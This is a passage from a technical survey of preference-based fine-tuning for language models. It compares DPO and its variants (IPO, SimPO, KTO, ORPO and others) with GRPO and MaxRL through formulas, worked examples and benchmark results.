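Song and colleagues prove that DPO can guarantee a good policy only under global coverage, meaning that every policy the network could represent gives each response at most $C$ times its probability under the reference model, for some fixed $C$. RLHF needs such a bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. Without global coverage, the policy that DPO finds can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though DPO is derived from a KL-regularised objective. A language model gives every response some probability, so a finite $C$ always exists, but for a response with a log-probability of −40 under the reference model it could be as large as $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$, which is too large for the guarantee to offer practical protection. Song and colleagues found that DPO improved when they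 added a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the policy.

Exact optimisation requires that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training reaches it. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can happen when the network cannot represent the optimal policy, even with unlimited clean data and a perfect optimiser. In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter, $\theta$, gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. It cannot make A more likely without making B less likely.

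Now suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. A usually wins, and with $\beta = 1$ the DPO loss is lowest near $\theta = 1$, where the implicit rewards of A and C differ by the correct amount. Moving the policy there lowers the probability of B, the best response, from 0.33 to 0.09 and the average reward to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move the same policy to about $\theta = -1$, raising the probability of B to about 0.66 and the average reward to 2.42. Coverage is sufficient here, with $C = 3$, so it does not explain the difference. When the policy cannot fit every comparison at once, DPO gives more weight to those that are most common in the dataset, whereas RLHF weights responses by how likely the policy is to produce them.

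A real language model has billions of parameters, so how often this happens in practice is an empirical question. Gopalan and colleagues provide indirect evidence from training Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data, using a version of DPO with auxiliary variables that absorb what the policy cannot represent. The model's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test rose from 25.4% to 39.3%, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO.

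The second part, reaching the optimum, never holds exactly, because developers stop training after a limited number of steps. Many policies have nearly the same loss at that point, and the displacement experiments show that the one a run reaches depends on the path gradient descent takes through the network's representations.

### Near-certain preferences

The equivalence result of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues required a finite best-fitting reward, and their best-known criticism of DPO concerns data for which none exists. For two responses that judges prefer in the proportion $p$ to $1-p$, the shared optimum satisfies

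$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the two responses equal probability and $\beta = 5$, a strong penalty. If judges prefer the first response 99% of the time, the optimal policy splits its probability 71% to 29%. If they always prefer it, the last term is infinite and the second response gets zero probability however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

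Few preferences are unanimous, but they can look unanimous in small samples. If people prefer one response 80% of the time and three of them judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it. With one label per pair, as in the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, every observed preference is unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three responses with one judgement for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. The trained policy put all its probability on the top response for every value of $\beta$ they tried. A response that never won in the data also ended with a probability of zero.

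In principle, RLHF has the same flaw, because a reward model fitted perfectly to such data would also need infinite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, so its scores stay moderate and the KL penalty in the second stage can still counterbalance them. DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. The protection isn't guaranteed in RLHF either, since InstructGPT's reward model overfitted within a single pass over shuffled pairs.

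The demonstration also exaggerates the problem for language models. It trained a policy of three independent numbers for 18,000 steps, while a language model shares its weights across many thousands of pairs, some of which conflict, and usually stops training long before its margins become extreme. In a run of limited length, $\beta$ still has a large effect. The gradient's weight falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3, and reaching that margin takes a relative change in log-probability of 30 with $\beta = 0.1$ but only 3 with $\beta = 1$. So $\beta$ influences how far the policy moves before the gradient fades, but the stopping point also matters because the loss itself sets no limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, a different loss that gives the margin a finite target.

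## How do the variants of DPO differ?

DPO's loss for one preference pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Researchers have changed almost every part of this expression. Some variants replace the function applied to the margin. Others remove the reference model from the margin, correct the margin for length, or add a second term to the loss. Others keep the formula and change the labels or the source of the pairs. Lambert points out that a variant is often a one-line change to the code.

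### The function applied to the margin

IPO, the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed for near-certain preferences, uses a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $h$ is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$, so the target of $1/(2\beta)$ corresponds to a margin of 1/2. The gradient widens the margin when it is below the target, as in DPO, but narrows it when it is above.

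IPO's target comes from a different goal, which is to maximise the probability that a response beats a random response from the source of the dataset, subject to the KL penalty. This reward cannot exceed 1, so it is never infinite and the KL penalty always has some effect. Suppose a dataset contains only two responses to a prompt, in equal numbers, and judges prefer the first with probability $p$. DPO's optimal margin is $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which rises from 1.4 at $p = 0.8$ to 4.6 at $p = 0.99$ and is infinite at $p = 1$. IPO's optimal margin is $p - \frac{1}{2}$, which is 0.30, 0.49 and 0.50 at the same values of $p$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 5$, judges unanimously preferred the first response, and DPO's optimum gave the second zero probability. IPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 52.5% and the second 47.5%.

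With one label per pair, IPO gives every pair the same target, however strong the preference was. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than the target, a policy with zero loss still makes that response more likely than the chosen one. For a pair with reference log-probabilities of −40 (chosen) and −38 (rejected), $\beta = 0.1$ sets a target of 5, so the chosen response's log-probability ends up 3 higher than the rejected one's. With $\beta = 0.5$ the target is 1, and it ends up 1 lower. IPO also controls only the ratio between the two probabilities, not their level, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes, so it doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.

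SLiC uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - m)$, whose gradient with respect to the margin $m$ is constant until $m$ reaches 1 and zero after that. The original SLiC-HF applies this loss to plain log-probabilities and adds a supervised term that raises the probability of a good response.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put these losses into one family, GPO. Predicting which of two responses won is a classification problem, and statisticians have long had a stock of convex loss functions for classification. Any such function $f$ that slopes downward at zero gives a preference loss $f(m)$. The logistic loss gives DPO, the hinge loss SLiC and the squared loss IPO, while several others had no acronym yet. The functions differ mainly in what happens as the margin grows:

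| Loss $f(m)$ | Upward push at $m = 0$ | At $m = 0.5$ | At $m = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Truncated squared | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | 2.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

Tang and colleagues set the squared loss's target margin to 1 instead of 1/2, which only rescales $\beta$. Near $m = 0$, a quadratic approximates every smooth $f$, so early in training these variants all behave like IPO with some value of $\beta$. DPO with a given $\beta$ begins like Tang and colleagues' squared loss with $\beta/2$, so using the same $\beta$ for both losses compares them at different strengths of regularisation.

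In the quadratic approximation, the second-order term keeps the policy near the reference model by penalising $h^2$, averaged over pairs in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the true KL penalty has the same form, except that the average is over the policy's own responses. Changing $f$ therefore changes how strongly the loss limits the policy's movement on the dataset's responses, but it doesn't add control over other responses.

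The experiments compared summarisation models trained with each loss in the family over a range of $\beta$, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. All the losses reached similar peak performance at a similar KL divergence. The squared losses peaked at $\beta$ of about 1 and most others at about 10.

### The reference model and length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, start from a mismatch between training and use. DPO's implicit reward depends on the reference model, which plays no part when the trained model generates text. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of their training pairs. SimPO uses that average as the reward:

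$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Meng and colleagues recommend $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5, far above DPO's typical 0.1, because averages are much smaller than sums. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the gradient's weight falls to one half when the chosen response's average is ahead by 0.5, which means its typical token is 1.65 times as probable as the rejected response's. The weight keeps shrinking beyond that point but never reverses, so $\gamma$ is a softer target than IPO's.

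A loss without a reference model needs to divide each response's log-probability by its length. If it uses summed log-probabilities instead, it has to inflate the probability of long text when the chosen response is longer. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model wrote longer and worse responses. DPO has less of this problem because subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of the effect of length. R-DPO keeps the reference model and corrects for the remaining effect by adding $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the margin, so a longer chosen response needs a smaller probability gain to satisfy the loss.

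SimPO drops the reference model that DPO uses to keep the trained model close to the starting model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that this saves 70 to 140 GB of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model, but warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training. DPO users can also reduce memory use by computing the reference log-probabilities in advance, which weakens the memory argument for SimPO. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed low in their SimPO runs, which they credit to a small learning rate and varied data. It may not stay low under a different training setup.

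*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) had already dropped the reference model for machine translation. Its method, CPO, addresses two limits of supervised fine-tuning: imitation is only as good as the human translations, and it cannot teach a model to reject their errors. For each sentence, developers collect a human translation, one from a stronger model such as GPT-4 and one from the model in training, and an automatic quality metric decides which to prefer. The loss is

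$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

CPO's loss has two terms. The first is DPO with a reference model that gives every response the same probability, as *InPars+* (2025) explains, and the second is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. CPO sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of averaging them, so response length affects the comparison. That probably matters less in translation, where two versions of a sentence have similar lengths, than in open-ended chat.

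### One pair under DPO, IPO and SimPO

Suppose training is under way and a pair has these values:

| | Tokens | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Policy's average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 100 | −86 | −80 | +6 | −0.80 |
| Rejected response | 40 | −30 | −32 | −2 | −0.80 |

DPO and IPO depend on the changes, which give $h = 6 - (-2) = 8$. SimPO depends on the averages, which are equal. Take $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and IPO, and $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO. The push on a log-probability is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to it:

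| Loss | Current state | Push on chosen response | Push on rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Margin 0.8, no target | +0.031 | −0.031 |
| IPO | $h = 8$, target 5 | −6.0 | +6.0 |
| SimPO | Averages differ by 0, $\gamma$ equivalent to 0.5 | +0.015 | −0.037 |

The signs and ratios can be compared between rows, but the sizes can't, because a different learning rate can cancel a constant factor. IPO reverses part of the earlier training because $h$ has passed its target. DPO keeps widening the margin, but its weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31. SimPO's weight is 0.73, because the chosen response is still no more likely per token than the rejected one. SimPO also pushes the rejected response down 2.5 times as hard as it pushes the chosen one up, which is the ratio of their lengths.

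At the start of training, all three losses would widen the gap for this pair. DPO and IPO give every pair equal weight at that point, whereas SimPO gives little weight to a pair whose chosen response already has a much higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

### Single responses labelled good or bad

Preference pairs are expensive to collect, but many products already record a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss designed for such single-response ratings. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, an account of how people judge uncertain outcomes.

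In prospect theory, people value an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains. The median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with gambles gave a gain of $z$ a value of $z^{0.88}$ and a loss of $z$ a value of $-2.25\,z^{0.88}$. A gain of \$100 is worth about 58 units and a loss of \$100 about −129. Each extra dollar gained or lost also matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point.

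KTO treats the implicit reward $\hat r$ as the outcome. Its reference point is $z = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function $\sigma$, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \, \sigma(z - \hat r) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U \, \sigma(\hat r - z) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

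Developers choose the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, and can use them to compensate when one label is much more common.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also use prospect theory to explain why earlier methods work. They define a class of "human-aware losses", which compare an implicit reward with a reference point, and prove that DPO and PPO's clipped objective belong to it. Across seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, DPO and an offline version of PPO matched or beat two losses outside the class, but the gap was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Two methods inside the class and two outside it are too few to show that belonging to the class caused the difference. The psychological evidence also concerns money, while KTO applies a different curve to log-probability ratios, so KTO has to be justified by its results, even though prospect theory suggested the form of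 its loss.

When trained on preference pairs split into one good and one bad example each, KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples.

KTO gives less weight than DPO to examples the model gets badly wrong. It weights each example in proportion to the slope of $\sigma$, which is 0.25 at the reference point and falls to 0.05 at a distance of 3 on either side. A response labelled good therefore has little effect if its implicit reward is 3 below the reference point, whereas DPO gives a pair with a margin of −3 a weight of 0.95. KTO's weighting protects training from wrong labels, but the model may never learn from correct examples that are hard. Because KTO doesn't compare two responses to the same prompt, it also loses the cancellation of anything that depends only on the prompt.

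### An added supervised term

*ORPO* (2024) merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage, starting from the pretrained model and using no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\Big(\log \frac{p_w}{1 - p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1 - p_l}\Big), \qquad p = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big)$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. The second compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the length-normalised probability. This second term pushes down the probability of the rejected response, which fine-tuning on the chosen response alone never does directly.

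Later work suggests that merging the stages was the weaker part of ORPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, show algebraically that the odds term already contains $-\log p_w$, so the supervised term partly repeats it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the original ORPO and with the odds term alone after a separate fine-tuning stage. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark where a GPT-4 model compares responses and the score adjusts for length, the original had a win rate of 14.8% and the two-stage version 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO.

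DPO-Positive, or DPOP, comes from the 2024 paper *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues and targets likelihood displacement. It adds a penalty inside the sigmoid that applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[h - \lambda \max\Big(0, \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

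In the earlier example of displacement, the chosen response's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected one's by 7. A penalty with $\lambda = 5$ lowers the expression inside the sigmoid from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises the loss from 0.437 to 0.644. Raising the chosen response's log-probability now counts six times as much as lowering the rejected one's. The penalty is the same even when the lost probability would have gone to better responses, so DPOP suits data whose chosen responses are worth imitating.

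### Noisy labels and ties

Conservative DPO assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are the wrong way round, and mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1 - \varepsilon) \log \sigma(m) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-m)$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this loss is lowest at a margin of $m = \log 9 \approx 2.2$. A wider margin raises the loss, so the correction for noise also gives DPO a finite target margin, similar to IPO's.

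Robust DPO, from the 2024 paper *Provably Robust DPO*, makes the same assumption but subtracts the second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1 - \varepsilon) \log \sigma(m) + \varepsilon \log \sigma(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random label flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels, so noise no longer biases the optimum. On a single pair with one fixed label, however, conservative DPO stops increasing the margin at 2.2, while robust DPO keeps pushing it up with a force that never falls below $\varepsilon/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, or 0.125 here. Robust DPO relies on conflicting labels elsewhere in the data to balance this push, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

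Some pairs have no clear winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 discarded pairs of similar quality. In the paper's translation and summarisation experiments, adding near-ties to ordinary DPO as if one side had won lowered performance but kept the policy closer to the reference model. Tied pairs no longer hurt performance when the Bradley–Terry model was extended to include ties. One version of this extension replaces the margin $m$ with $m - \log 3$ for clear wins and pushes $m$ towards zero for ties.

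Offset DPO also subtracts an amount from the margin, scaled by how strongly judges preferred the chosen response. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, uses its abbreviation, ODPO, for online DPO instead. Other methods handle disagreement between groups of annotators. Liu and colleagues list one that minimises the loss of the worst-served group and is also called GRPO, though it is unrelated to DeepSeek's method.

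### The source of the pairs

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset with pairs generated during training. The current policy writes two or more responses to a prompt, a reward model or another judge picks a winner and a loser, and the policy trains on that pair. Iterated DPO does this in rounds, training on a large batch of pairs before generating the next batch with the updated policy. Both address DPO's coverage problem, because a bad response that becomes likely will soon appear in the data and be marked as the loser. However, both require text generation and a separate judge during training, and DPO's main attraction was that it avoided them.

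A compromise that takes less compute is to generate pairs once, from the starting model. In one setup, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and used a small ranking model to choose the best and the worst.

Training on fresh pairs also changes the solution to IPO's loss. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), online IPO is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play. Ignoring the effect of regularisation, this equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and it exists even when preferences are cyclic.

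Researchers haven't settled why online and iterated training help. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which a key factor was the explicit preference model that labels the new pairs. Zhang's offline method, DP3O, first fits such a model and then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities instead of hard labels. This resembles conservative DPO with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each pair. Lambert reports that including some of the model's own responses helped in Tülu 3, but describes later work in which the quality gap between the two responses mattered more than which models wrote them. Olmo 3 relied on this gap, pairing chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

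### What remains after retuning

Many of the reported differences between these losses shrink when researchers tune each one equally well. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses in the same pipeline, with a separate fine-tuning stage. They gave every loss a $\beta$ parameter and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. They found no consistent difference between losses that use the ratio to a reference model and losses that use ORPO's odds. The setup can matter a lot for IPO. On Mistral 7B, trained on the same public datasets, Meng and colleagues measured AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 11.8% for IPO and 15.1% for DPO. In the later study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO had the highest score of all eight losses, at 24.5%. Tuning may not explain the whole change, because the later study's notation implies that its IPO averages log-probabilities over tokens.

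Whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise did still affect the results. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, so their loss depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. The other four losses are pointwise and raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.0% to 21.5% when trained with pairwise losses and 13.5% to 17.3% with pointwise ones. Mistral 7B showed the same separation. A 3-billion-parameter model showed no clear gap, and on simple summarisation, models trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons.

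Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't change the ranking. Their evidence covers only offline training on fixed pairs, and they did not test KTO, which also scores responses one at a time. Li's controlled test also suggests that the differences between losses are small, since none of the 20 variants significantly beat DPO.

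Variants with similar scores can still have different requirements:

| Variant | Change to DPO | Reference model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Yes | Pairs |
| IPO | Squared loss with a finite target | Yes | Pairs |
| SLiC-HF | Hinge loss on log-probabilities, plus a supervised term | No | Pairs and good responses |
| R-DPO | Length correction added to the margin | Yes | Pairs |
| SimPO | Average log-probability, with a target margin | No | Pairs |
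| CPO | Reference model removed, supervised term added | No | Pairs |
| KTO | Each response compared with a shared reference point | Yes | Single responses labelled good or bad |
| ORPO | Odds ratio plus a supervised term | No | Pairs |
| DPOP | Penalty if the chosen response becomes less likely | Yes | Pairs |
| Conservative DPO | Loss for the opposite label mixed in | Yes | Pairs and an estimated error rate |
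| Robust DPO | Loss for the opposite label subtracted | Yes | Pairs and an estimated error rate |
| Offset DPO | Required margin grows with strength of preference | Yes | Pairs with strength ratings |
| DPO with ties | Preference model that allows ties | Yes | Pairs, some labelled as ties |
| Online or iterated DPO | Fresh pairs from the current policy | Yes | Prompts and a judge or reward model |

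## What does GRPO optimise?

In online DPO, a judge compares the policy's own responses two at a time. GRPO also trains on the policy's own responses, but it scores a whole group of them and compares each score with the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) introduced GRPO as a form of PPO that needs less memory and compute, for training on mathematics. Most of its changes to PPO affect only how advantages are estimated, but dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also changes the objective being optimised.

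### The algorithm

Shao and colleagues argue that PPO's critic is not only expensive but also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the finished response, while the critic has to make a prediction at every token. GRPO drops the critic and generates more responses instead. For each prompt $x$, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_G$.
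2. A reward model or an automatic check gives each response a reward $r_i$.
3. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean reward $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$, so $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma_r$.
4. Every token of response $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$, and gradient ascent increases

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \frac{1}{G\,|y_i|} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i, \; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\,\big(u_{i,t} - \log u_{i,t} - 1\big) \Big]$$

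The first term in the brackets is PPO's clipped expression, where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token $t$ in response $i$. The second is a KL penalty, where $u_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. InstructGPT subtracted its KL penalty from the reward, but GRPO puts the penalty in the loss so that it doesn't complicate calculating the advantages. Dividing by $|y_i|$ averages over the response's tokens, which several variants change.

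In DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, using about 144,000 mathematics questions, 64 responses per question and $\beta = 0.04$. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The rewards came from a learned reward model. Using GRPO with right-or-wrong checks became popular a year later with DeepSeek-R1. Shao and colleagues also made only one update per batch of responses, so every importance ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

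Without the critic, the basic version of GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a solution makes a false start, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the tokens of the false start get the same positive advantage as the rest. Over many groups this tends to average out, because harmful steps appear more often in responses that fail, but it adds noise. To vary the advantage within a response, Shao and colleagues also tried using a separate reward model to score each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

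### A group of eight

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and the policy generates eight responses to a prompt, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each correct response then has an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.73$, and each incorrect one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$.

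| Correct responses out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight responses are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean. The formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero. The rewards then contribute no gradient.

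In the group with two correct responses, the rewards minus the mean are 0.75 and −0.25, a ratio of 3 to 1 in magnitude. Dividing by 0.43 increases both magnitudes but keeps their ratio the same. The division therefore changes the size of this prompt's contribution to the policy update relative to other prompts in the batch, but not its direction.

### What the division maximises

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is $p$, so a plain policy gradient increases $p$, averaged over prompts. Subtracting the group mean does not change this objective. Because the mean includes the response's own reward, it shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses. This factor is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) avoids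 the factor by comparing each response with the average of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the two advantages differ only by this factor.

The standard deviation is different, because it varies with $p$. In a very large group the mean is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Leaving aside clipping and the KL term, the expected update for the prompt is then

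$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta \, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big)$$

The last step holds because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. So with large groups GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, as Davis and Recht showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). They found that other ways of weighting the samples also correspond to increasing functions of $p$:

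| Divide $r_i - \bar r$ by | Goal with large groups | Weight at $p = 0.05$ | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.95$ | Advantages with 2 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (RLOO, Dr. GRPO) | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.75, −0.25 |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| Mean (MaxRL) | $\log p$ | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 | +3.00, −1.00 |
| Variance | $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21 | 4.0 | 21 | +4.00, −1.33 |

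Dr. GRPO (2025) omits the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and MaxRL (2026) divides by the mean reward instead. A prompt's weight is the derivative of the objective with respect to its success rate $p$, so it measures how much a small gain in $p$ counts. Under GRPO, raising one prompt's success rate from 5% to 6% counts about 2.2 times as much as raising another prompt's from 50% to 51%. Under the plain policy gradient, the two gains count equally. GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right, which is harder to justify.

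A prompt's influence also depends on how easily $p$ moves, and near 0 or 1 it moves slowly. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of success on each prompt, so that $p$ has a slope of $p(1-p)$. Multiplying this slope by the weight gives the push on the parameter:

| Goal | Push at $p = 0.05$ | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
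| $\log p$ | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Under GRPO, the prompts that the policy gets right about half the time still affect the update most, although dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards narrows their lead over harder and easier prompts. If the objective were $\log p$, the hardest prompts would affect the update most.

### Training on correct responses, and MaxRL

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to learn from checked answers. Developers generate several responses, discard the incorrect ones and do supervised fine-tuning on the rest. This procedure has no baseline and never pushes a response down, but it also climbs a function of $p$, because

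$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average fine-tuning gradient over correct responses, so following it maximises $\log p$. Davis and Recht note that this is exact if developers keep sampling until they have a set number of correct responses. It is approximate with a fixed number of samples, because a hard prompt may yield no correct response.

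Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what the fixed-sample version optimises and built MaxRL on it. They start from the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^m}{m}$$

Here $(1-p)^m$ is the probability that $m$ independent attempts all fail. Maximising $\log p$ therefore means raising the chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts, for every $m$, with weight $1/m$. The plain policy gradient keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over the correct responses among $G$ samples optimises exactly the first $G$ terms. Generating more responses per prompt thus brings the objective closer to $\log p$, whereas for the plain policy gradient it only reduces noise in the gradient estimate. *RL2ML* (2026) builds other objectives between $p$ and $\log p$ that keep this exact match between the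 samples and the objective.

Up to this point, MaxRL is the same as rejection sampling with a fixed number of samples. In practice, it also adds a baseline, which makes it a one-line change to GRPO. The code divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation.

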